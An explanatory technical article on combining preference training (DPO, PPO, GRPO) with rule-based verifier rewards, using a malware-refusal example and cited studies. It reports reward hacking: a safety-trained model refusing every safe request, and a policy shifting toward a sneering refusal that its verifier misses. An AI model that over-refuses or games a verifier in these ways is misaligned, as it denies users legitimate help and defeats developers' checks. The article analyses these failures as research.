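# Adding rule-satisfaction rewards to preference training of generative models

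## Training on preferences, and what rules and verifiers are

Preference training is a late stage in building a generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot. People compare the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more outputs like the ones they chose. The method suits qualities that are easier to recognise than to define, such as tact or clarity. Other requirements are easy to write down, and a developer may want the model to meet them even if the people comparing outputs don't care about them.

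Suppose a user asks a chatbot for working malware, which the developer has decided it must refuse to provide. The model produces two refusals. The first is long and warm. It apologises, explains how malware hurts ordinary people, suggests a course in defensive security, and calls the request reprehensible. The second says only, "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." People who like warm, detailed answers pick the first, but it breaks the developer's rule that refusals must not be judgmental. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) includes this rule among those written for a chat model at OpenAI, and gives calling a request reprehensible as an example of a breach.

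The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The *reference model* is a frozen copy of it from before preference training. The two refusals, together with the choice people made between them, form a *preference pair*. A *rule* is an explicit condition on outputs, such as "Refusals should not be judgmental", and a *verifier* judges whether an output satisfies it. For a rule about tone, the verifier is usually another language model that answers a yes-or-no question, which is called a *learned* verifier. For a rule such as "use at most 200 words", a few lines of code can do the check, which is called a *coded* verifier.

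Developers do tell the people doing the comparing (the labellers) about the rule, with mixed results. Mu and colleagues describe labellers who, when ranking answers to messages about self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. Labellers use their own judgment where the instructions leave a gap, and correcting the result often means collecting the data again.

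### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair records which output won, but not by how much. To turn many such records into a score, most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives every output $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability that one output beats another depend only on the difference:

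$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Two outputs with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward output a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each output's reward with some random error, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, and picks the output whose reward seems larger.

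A *reward model* is a network with parameters $\phi$ that estimates $r$. Its score is the *preference reward*. The developer fits it by making the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the output that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. A pair in which the network already scores the winner 1 higher contributes a loss of 0.31. If the network scores the loser 1 higher, the pair contributes 1.31, so the wrongly ordered pairs do most of the teaching.

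In OpenAI's 2022 paper on its InstructGPT models, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers ranked four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. To build the reward model, which had 6 billion parameters, the researchers took a fine-tuned language model, replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and trained it on those pairs. The reward is noisy because labellers disagree and the model predicts their choices imperfectly. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on four groups of labellers predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time.

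Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction, so only differences between rewards matter. This is harmless, but a more serious limitation is that a single reward cannot represent cyclic preferences, which can arise in a group even when each person is consistent. In an example from Zeng and colleagues, three people rank three answers from best to worst as 3, 1, 2, as 2, 3, 1, and as 1, 2, 3. By two votes to one, the group prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, so no set of rewards can match all three preferences.

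### The objective, and two ways to pursue it

With a reward in hand, the obvious plan is to train the policy to score as high as possible. Developers add a brake:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own outputs, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it saw in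 training, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Published values of $\beta$ run from about 0.03 to 0.5, though they are hard to compare because reward models differ widely in the range of their scores.

Nobody can compute this objective exactly because there are too many possible outputs, so reinforcement learning approximates it by sampling. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy generates an output, the reward model scores the finished text, and a separate value model estimates the expected score at each token (a word or piece of a word). A token's *advantage* is how far the result exceeds or falls short of that estimate. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a way to keep each step small. Once the ratio of a token's new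 probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1, pushing it further brings no gain. In the usual implementation, described in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), only the last token receives the reward model's score, while every token receives its own share of the KL penalty.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ outputs and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

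$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four outputs earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first output gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Every token in an output gets that output's advantage. The KL penalty moves from the reward to the loss, and the clipping stays as in PPO. An output's advantage depends on the other outputs in its group, and *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate is less informative when the group is small or its rewards vary little. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 outputs per question. The method was first used for mathematics, but the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes its use in general post-training, including to bring a model closer to human preferences.

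### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues derived direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that optimizes the same objective with no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

It starts from the policy that solves the objective exactly. For any reward $r$, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

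where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the optimum, put $\pi^*$ into the objective for one prompt. The expression rearranges to $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. In words, the ideal policy keeps the reference model's distribution and reweights each output by the exponential of its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an output that scores 0.1 above another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as it was before.

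The formula is of little direct use, since no one can add up $Z(x)$ over every possible text. But it can run backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

so the reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio plus a term that is the same for every output to the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. In that difference the awkward term cancels:

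$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

What remains is to write the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, and to put the difference into the reward model's loss. With $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ as shorthand for one output's term, the loss is

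$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The quantity $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ is the *implicit reward*. It replaces the reward model's score, and the developer can compute it from the policy and the reference model at any time. At the start of training the two models are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has the same weight in the gradient. As training proceeds, pairs that the implicit reward still orders wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model can degenerate.

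DPO and PPO share an objective in theory but perform differently in practice. DPO did better in the original experiments, where GPT-4 judged its summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO. Zeng and colleagues cite a later comparison on dialogue in which PPO won 42% of the time, DPO won 30%, and the rest were ties. They also give a toy case that explains part of the gap. The reference model splits its probability evenly between two outputs and gives a third none, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second output has probability zero, even if the policy moves much of the freed probability to the third output, which no labeller ever saw. This cannot happen under the full objective, because the optimal policy only reweights outputs the reference model already produces.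 Ordinary DPO also never scores fresh outputs, so a verifier cannot catch a rule violation that appears only during training.

### Reward hacking

All of these methods raise a score that stands in for something else. *Reward hacking* is a rise in the training reward without a matching rise in what the reward was meant to measure.

To prepare a baseline for their experiments, Mu and colleagues had labellers rate outputs under detailed safety instructions, mixed the results into the reward model's training data, and ran PPO. The resulting model scored perfectly on safety but refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Only a third of the data for safe requests contained a bad refusal ranked low, so overall, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored a needless refusal almost as high as a helpful answer, even though the safety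 data made up just 1% of its training data. The researchers fixed this by adding a refusal as a poor answer for every safe request, and the next model no longer refused everything.

A verifier adds another score for the policy to exploit. For example, it may pass a contemptuous refusal that contains no phrase it classifies as judgmental. This is a *false acceptance*, a verdict that an output satisfies a rule when it does not.

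### Where a rule can enter

A developer who wants the malware refusal to be warm and nonjudgmental can build the rule into the reward, the margin, or the choice of pairs.

The reward is the most direct route. The verifier scores each output that the policy samples, and the developer adds this *rule reward*, multiplied by a *rule weight* $\lambda$, to the preference reward:

$$r_{\text{total}}(x,y) = r_{\text{pref}}(x,y) + \lambda\, r_{\text{rule}}(x,y)$$

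PPO or GRPO then proceeds as before. Mu and colleagues' Rule Based Rewards have this form, and the term they add is a weighted sum of many verdicts. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a variant in which the training reward on harmless prompts is the average of a preference reward model's score and GPT-5-mini's verdict on whether the response is a refusal.

In a preference loss, the *margin* is the minimum amount by which the winner's implicit reward should exceed the loser's. Plain DPO sets no margin, but a developer can add one and make it larger when the winner follows a rule that the loser breaks.

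A developer can use the verifier to choose preference pairs without changing the reward or the loss. The verifier's result determines which output is preferred, so that the curt refusal now beats the warm, judgmental one, or whether to drop the pair. The risk is that the reward model learns something other than the rules from the comparisons. This happened with the model that refused every safe request, even though its labellers had the rules in front of them.

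## How a rule is turned into a score

Developers must turn a rule such as "Refusals should not be judgmental" into a number before they can use it in a reward. They word the rule so that a verifier can apply it, split it if it contains several requirements, get a verdict on each part, and combine the verdicts into one score.

### Wording and splitting

A verifier usually checks a single output against a rule without an explanation of what the rule's author meant. *PanCanBench* (2026), a benchmark on pancreatic cancer, therefore specifies that scoring items should be complete sentences, make sense alone, and earn full credit or none wherever possible. "Be kind when refusing" would be a poor item because two readers could disagree about whether a curt refusal is kind. They would be less likely to disagree about "The refusal does not criticise the user for asking."

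A longer rule has to be split into separate yes-or-no statements. For example, "Apologise in one sentence and don't lecture" becomes "the response apologises", "the apology is one sentence long" and "the response doesn't lecture". Code can check the length but not the lecturing. A list of such statements is called a *rubric*, and each statement is a *criterion*. Criteria are often weighted, and a rubric is often written for a single prompt.

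The developer must also decide what "yes" means for a prohibition. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models that answer questions about images, words each pitfall as something the answer avoids, so "yes" is always good. In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, a prohibition describes the bad behaviour and carries negative points, so "yes" is bad. A developer who mixes up the two conventions will reward the policy for violations.

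### Sparrow, an early design

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained DeepMind's dialogue agent Sparrow, starting from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Their training, including the reinforcement learning stage, used 23 written rules. They kept the rules short and self-contained because a human rater would see a different one in each dialogue. A typical rule is "Do not make statements which are threatening."

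To collect data, the researchers showed a rater one rule and asked them to talk the model into breaking it. The rater then rated the outcome on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers dropped the "unsure" answers and labeled the rest as either "break" or "follow". This task alone yielded 14,576 dialogues.

With these ratings they fine-tuned a copy of Chinchilla into a classifier. Its input is a dialogue, one rule, and the question of whether Sparrow followed that rule. Training raises the probability of the rater's answer, "Yes" or "No". Because the classifier is *rule-conditioned*, meaning that the rule is part of its input, one model handles all 23 rules. The dialogue comes before the rule in the prompt, so the computer can process the dialogue once and reuse the result for every rule.

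The preference model is separate. Raters picked the best of several replies, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices. They then used the two models together in two ways. The first was *reranking*, which leaves the policy alone. Sparrow writes eight candidate replies, half of them based on web search results, and the user sees the one with the highest score:

$$R_{\text{rerank}} = \sigma\big(R_{\text{pref}} - \bar R_{\text{pref}}\big)\,\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

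$\bar R_{\text{pref}}$ is the average preference score on held-out data, and $p_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. Because the two parts are multiplied, a reply with a high preference score loses much of its overall score if it clearly breaks a rule.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers added the parts instead:

$$R_{\text{agent}} = \tilde R_{\text{pref}} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde R_{\text{rule}_i} - \big(c\,T + d\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{invalid}}\big)$$

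The last bracket contains a small penalty $c$ for each of the reply's $T$ tokens and a large penalty $d$ for bad formatting. A tilde marks a normalised score. Because the two models' scores have different ranges, the researchers subtracted a running mean from each score and divided the result by a running standard deviation. The rule weight $\lambda$ is 1 after normalisation. If each rule has its own running statistics, as the formula suggests, a rule that Sparrow rarely breaks has a small standard deviation, so one breach of it lowers the reward more than a breach of a commonly broken rule, regardless of which rule matters more.

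The finished system used both reinforcement learning and reranking. Raters who tried to make it break a particular rule judged that they had succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters also preferred its replies to those of Chinchilla with only a prompt. Tests without reranking or web search isolate the effect of the rule reward. In those tests, training on the preference reward alone made replies much more popular but increased violations. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did training on adversarial conversations. Using both gave the lowest violation rate while keeping most of the popularity.

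Sparrow improved little or not at all on the rules about stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspect that search results supported bad answers, and that many preference raters had never seen the rules and so picked replies that broke them. The researchers had also limited data collection on distressing topics to protect the raters. The rule against microaggressions had 515 ratings, compared with 4,302 for the rule against claiming feelings or opinions.

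Glaese and colleagues also compared specific rules with one general rule against harmful statements. Raters agreed more when they used the specific rules, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53 compared with 0.37 for the general rule (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A rule-conditioned classifier had an 85% chance of ranking a violating dialogue above a clean one, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier trained on the same few hundred dialogues. However, in at least 19 of 566 dialogues, raters probing the general rule found harms that no specific rule covered, which is a reason to keep one broad rule as well.

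### What each kind of verifier can judge

Sparrow's developers used a trained classifier for every rule. Later developers often match the verifier to the rule.

*Coded checks* suit rules about form, such as length, layout or a required keyword. They take little compute and give the same result every time. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to use tools safely, uses code for every check but one. A program can check whether an agent called the right tool, but a language model decides whether a reply amounts to a refusal. Code handles meaning badly. For example, when Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a small model, GPT-4o-mini, write some of the checks in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, it handled a rule about a text's topic by writing code that looked for a keyword such as "education".

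*Trained classifiers* can judge tone and intent quickly, but they may fail on rules unlike those in their training data. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested safety classifiers on 543 conversations governed by rules that a company might write for its own chatbot. They report F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real violations that are flagged. LlamaGuard3 scored 13.1% and WildGuard 20.9%, though they average 72% and 80% on six standard safety benchmarks. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter classifier, also called DynaGuard, scored 73.1% on rules it had not seen in training. GPT-4o-mini scored 70.1% with only a prompt.

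The variety of the training rules seems to explain most of the gain. In a test on a smaller model, training on safety data raised F1 on the company rules from 26.7% to 33.3%, while training on varied rules raised it to 75.4%. Hoover and colleagues labeled the conversations by having GPT-4o judge one rule at a time, because general-purpose models do best that way. Human reviewers agreed with 92.6% of the labels in a sample weighted toward difficult cases.

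*Prompted judges* are general-purpose language models that read the rule and the output and return a verdict. They need no training and work with any written rule, but they can be too lenient. Su and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, 820 pieces of writing with instructions that combined limits on form, such as word counts, with demands about tone or topic. The model accepted 347 of the 429 outputs that broke their instructions and rejected only 2 of the 391 that complied. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. A prompt that made the model list the constraints and check them step by step cut the false acceptances to 41 but raised the false rejections to 173.

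*Hybrids* check some constraints with code and others with a language model. In Su and colleagues' system, a language model breaks the instruction into constraints and writes a logical formula that connects them. It writes code for constraints on form and a short prompt for each constraint on meaning. A logic solver combines the verdicts into a yes or no. With GPT-4.1 in every role, this system made 23 false acceptances and 18 wrongful rejections. A version without the coded checks made 81 false acceptances and 49 wrongful rejections, so splitting the instruction and combining the verdicts by logic removed most of the plain judge's errors even without code. However, the benchmark favours code because eight of its ten constraint types concern form. The design also needs a capable model. With GPT-4o-mini, the hybrid did worse than a plain judge because the model misclassified at least one constraint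 in 508 of the 820 instructions and so wrote code for questions of meaning.

A hybrid can also include the preference reward. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds a preference model's score to the scores of two verifiers, one for facts and one for constraints on form, with every weight set to 1. A language model chooses which verifiers each prompt needs. The verifier for form extracts the constraints, writes and runs a Python check for each, and averages the results, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. On 444 pairs in which one output met every constraint and the other did not, the system picked the compliant output 75.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% when a language model scored the outputs directly instead of using coded checks. Choosing the right verifier by hand raised accuracy only to 77.5%. But with a weaker language model and pairs that tested factual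 correctness, choosing by hand raised accuracy from 66.4% to 79.5%, so the choice of verifier can be a large source of error.

### Combining the verdicts

Let $s_i$ be 1 if criterion $i$ holds and 0 if it does not, let $w_i$ be its weight, and let $p_i$ be a verifier's estimate of the probability that it holds. Common ways to combine $n$ verdicts are:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{rubric}} = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

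$$R_{\text{product}} = \prod_{i} p_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{gate}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if every } s_i = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the rubric formula, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as the standard choice, a negative weight marks bad behaviour, and clipping raises any total below zero to zero. In the other formulas every criterion describes good behaviour. For an output that meets nine rules of ten, the results are far apart:

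| Method | Assumption | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Any one rule missed | 0.90 |
| Weighted rubric | One rule weighs 5, the rest 1; the output misses a light rule | 0.93 |
| Weighted rubric | Same weights; the output misses the heavy rule | 0.64 |
| Rubric with a negative criterion | Nine met rules weigh 1 each; the broken prohibition weighs −5 | 0.44 |
| Geometric mean, as in Sparrow's reranking | Estimates of 0.99 for nine rules and 0.01 for the tenth | 0.63 |
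| Product | Same estimates | 0.009 |
| All-or-nothing gate | Any one rule missed | 0 |

Suppose nine of the ten rules concern style and the tenth forbids supplying working malware. If the score is the mean, a well-written reply that supplies the malware gets 0.90, while a reply that withholds it but breaks two style rules gets 0.80. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls it *compensation* when an output makes up for failing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones. A larger weight on the critical rule reduces the problem, and a gate removes it.

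An all-or-nothing gate gives an output that meets nine of ten rules the same reward as one that meets none. If the policy follows each of ten rules 80% of the time, independently, only about 11% of its outputs follow all ten. With GRPO and groups of eight outputs, about 40% of groups would contain no output that follows all ten. Every output in such a group gets the same rule reward, so the policy learns nothing from the rule reward for that group.

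Many recent designs therefore gate only the most important rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) computes a weighted sum, then sets it to zero if the output fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. In *V-Rubrics*, a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for everything else. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes grouping criteria so that each group earns credit only if all its criteria are met, then adding up the group scores.

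The stage at which scores are clipped also matters. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), HealthBench's official method lets a single conversation score below zero and clips only the average over all conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) gives pseudocode that clips the score of every response. If a developer trains on scores clipped that way, further violations don't lower the score of an output already at zero.

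Averaging also gives each rule less weight as the list grows, since breaking one rule out of 100 lowers the score by only 0.01. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) avoid this by choosing five rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of outputs and averaging the scores on those five. They favour rules that are relevant to the prompt and on which the two outputs differ most. For a question about putting out a fire at work, a rule on sexual harassment would only add noise.

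*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that rules with equal weights can still have unequal influence on the total score. For example, a judge that returns graded scores might give an output 0.9 for meeting one rule and 0.1 for breaking it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another rule. The first rule then changes the total four times as much. According to *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), a plain sum also ignores that some criteria depend on others. For example, a reply that does not refuse should earn nothing for the criterion "The reply explains why it refuses".

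A developer can give a judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall score instead of combining separate verdicts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) compares the two methods and notes that asking for one score avoids tuning weights by hand. However, the developer no longer sees which rule an output broke. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two such judges and gives more weight to the more confident one.

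It is unclear how much the choice of formula matters. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the same criteria and verdicts but varied how they were weighted and combined, and found no consistent gain in accuracy. The design of the criteria mattered more. But that experiment scored finished outputs. During training, a policy can shift its behaviour toward whatever the formula rewards, so compensation may do more damage.

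### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a verifier judges each of ten rules correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent. All ten verdicts on an output are then right with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$, so an all-or-nothing gate would reject about 40% of fully compliant outputs. Errors by a single language model are unlikely to be independent, because a confusing passage can cause errors on several rules at once. If the errors always occurred together, all ten verdicts would be right 95% of the time.

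Even a single verdict on the whole output can mislead when compliance is rare. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that comply, $f_a$ the share of violating outputs that the verifier accepts, and $f_r$ the share of compliant outputs that it rejects. Then

$$P(\text{complies}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{b\,(1-f_r)}{b\,(1-f_r) + (1-b)\,f_a}$$

If 100 of 1,000 outputs comply with a rule, and a verifier misjudges 5% of the compliant outputs and 5% of the noncompliant ones, it accepts 95 of the compliant outputs and 45 of the other 900. About 68% of the 140 accepted outputs therefore comply. If half of the 1,000 outputs complied, the share of accepted outputs that comply would be 95%.

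Error rates near 5% are realistic for a good verifier. The hybrid verifier that Su and colleagues built with GPT-4.1 accepted 5.4% of violating outputs and rejected 4.6% of compliant ones. In their benchmark, 48% of all outputs comply, as did 94% of the outputs the hybrid accepted. If only 10% of all outputs complied and the error rates stayed the same, that share of accepted outputs would fall to 66%. For the plain GPT-4.1 judge it would fall from 53% to 12%, so an output the judge accepted would be barely more likely to comply than one picked at random.

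If a developer keeps accepted outputs as examples of good behaviour, these mistakes go directly into the examples. Reinforcement learning tolerates them better if they are random. With 5% errors each way, a compliant output gets an average reward of 0.95 and a violating one 0.05, so the reward still strongly favours compliance. For the plain judge, the averages are 0.99 and 0.81, so the signal is much weaker. Both calculations assume fixed error rates, but the rates can change during training because the policy can learn which violations the verifier accepts.

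## What the rule reward does to the distribution that training aims at

Preference training aims at the distribution that maximises its objective. For a preference reward alone, that target is the reference model's distribution with every output reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The derivation holds for any reward, so it also covers a preference reward $r$ plus a rule reward. Let $v(x,y)$ be the verifier's verdict, 1 for an output it accepts and 0 for one it rejects. With rule weight $\lambda$, the target is

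$$\pi^*_\lambda(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_\lambda(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)+\lambda\,v(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z_\lambda(x)$ again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the two rewards act as separate factors. Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, use this to treat the reference model, already tilted toward the developer's own goals, as a new reference model for preference training. Tilting toward people's preferences first and the rule second leads to the same place.

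For two outputs to the same prompt, $Z_\lambda(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*_\lambda(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*_\lambda(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\cdot e^{(r_1-r_2)/\beta}\cdot e^{\lambda(v_1-v_2)/\beta}$$

If the verifier accepts the first output and rejects the second, the last factor is $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. If it accepts both, the factor is 1, and the rule reward does not change how the policy chooses between them. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor for a fixed penalty on unsafe outputs. The factor $e^{\lambda/\beta}$ also multiplies the overall odds that an output is accepted. With $\lambda/\beta = 2$, those odds are multiplied by 7.4, so a prompt with a 50% acceptance rate moves to 88%. If the rule reward is the mean of ten verdicts, each rule contributes a factor of only $e^{\lambda/(10\beta)}$.

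### Four refusals

Suppose the policy can give only four replies to the earlier malware request, and the rule is that refusals must not be judgmental. A is a long, warm refusal that calls the request reprehensible. B is a friendly refusal without the moralising. C is the curt "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." D is a sarcastic refusal that sneers at the user in words the verifier does not classify as judgmental. B and C follow the rule and A and D break it, but the verifier flags only A.

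The reference model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their preference rewards are 2, 1, 0 and −1. With $\beta = 1$ and no rule reward, A's weight is $0.4\,e^2 \approx 2.96$, B's is 0.82, C's is 0.20 and D's is 0.04. Adding a rule reward multiplies the last three by $e^\lambda$. Dividing each weight by the total gives the target:

| Rewards used | A | B | C | D | Truly compliant (B + C) |
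|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only ($\lambda = 0$) | 73.7% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 25% |
| Both, $\lambda = 2$ | 27.5% | 56.2% | 13.8% | 2.5% | 70% |
| Both, $\lambda = 4$ | 4.9% | 73.7% | 18.1% | 3.3% | 92% |
| Both, $\lambda \to \infty$ | 0% | 77.5% | 19.0% | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| Rule only, $\lambda \to \infty$ | 0% | 50.0% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 83% |

The rule reward drives out A but makes D almost four times as common, because D gets the same bonus as B and C. A larger $\lambda$ cannot reduce D's share. The preference reward, which the last row leaves out, keeps D rare because people dislike sarcasm, so it happens to offset the verifier's mistake.

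That protection depends on the preference rewards. Suppose the labellers found the sarcasm funny, and D's preference reward is 2 instead of −1. As $\lambda$ grows, D's probability now tends to 42%, and true compliance never exceeds 58%. Dropping the preference reward would give 83% true compliance. The preference reward makes the undetected violation more common, rather than less, when D's reward is above about 0.71. This threshold is the logarithm of the average of $e^r$ over the compliant outputs, weighted by the reference model.

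The same verifier therefore has different error rates on different policies. It accepts 20% of the reference model's violating outputs (D has probability 0.1, and A and D together have 0.5). Preference training with the original rewards makes D rare, which lowers the rate to 1.2%. When D is funny, the rate is 20% again, and fewer outputs comply even before the rule reward is added. To predict the effect of a large $\lambda$, a developer should measure the verifier on outputs from a policy already trained on preferences, because the limit in the table is the share of that policy's accepted outputs that comply.

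Lowering $\beta$ also strengthens the effect of the rule, but it magnifies differences in preference reward too. With $\lambda = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the factor $e^{\lambda/\beta}$ is the same as with $\lambda = 4$ and $\beta = 1$, but B is 11 times as likely as C instead of 4 times, and A keeps 14% of the probability instead of 5%. With no KL penalty, the target would put all its probability on B, the output with the highest total reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse* and note that it would happen even with a perfect reward. Raising $\lambda$ instead preserves the variety among accepted outputs.

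Training may never reach these targets. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a value within the published range, the factor is about 22,000, which would almost eliminate the violations that the verifier detects on most prompts. If a policy trained with these settings still often breaks the rule in ways the verifier detects, the weight is probably not the problem.

### Rewarding compliance or penalising violations

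Training has the same target distribution whether a developer adds $\lambda$ to the reward of each accepted output or subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward of each rejected one. The bonus is $\lambda v$ and the penalty is $-\lambda(1-v) = \lambda v - \lambda$, so the two rewards differ only by the constant $\lambda$, which cancels when the distribution is normalized by $Z_\lambda(x)$.

Any reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels in this way. Badrinath and colleagues rely on this when they subtract a learned estimate of the average auxiliary reward for each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so with the same samples its updates would be identical under either scheme. In PPO the value model has to learn the constant, so the two runs can differ early on.

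The equivalence breaks down when some outputs get neither the reward nor the penalty. Suppose a user asks how computer viruses spread, and the policy can answer, refuse politely or refuse judgmentally. The rule about refusals does not apply to an answer, so the developer gives it zero. With $\lambda/\beta = 2$, the schemes have these effects:

| Change in odds | Reward for polite refusals | Penalty for judgmental refusals |
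|---|---|---|
| Polite against judgmental refusal | × 7.4 | × 7.4 |
| Polite refusal against answer | × 7.4 | unchanged |
| Judgmental refusal against answer | unchanged | ÷ 7.4 |

Both schemes make the policy more polite when it refuses. But the reward also encourages it to refuse harmless questions, whereas the penalty makes refusing less common overall. However, penalties can teach a policy to do as little as possible. If the developer counts an answer as compliant, the two schemes again differ only by a constant, and both have the effects the table lists for the penalty.

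If a verifier judges every sentence and the developer adds up the results, rewarding each clean sentence favours long outputs, while penalising each bad sentence does not. The two schemes differ by $\lambda$ times the number of sentences, and the policy controls that number.

### Conditioning on the rule

Many verifiers estimate a probability $p(x,y)$ that an output complies. If the developer sets the rule reward to $\beta \log p$, the exponential undoes the logarithm:

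$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,p(x,y)$$

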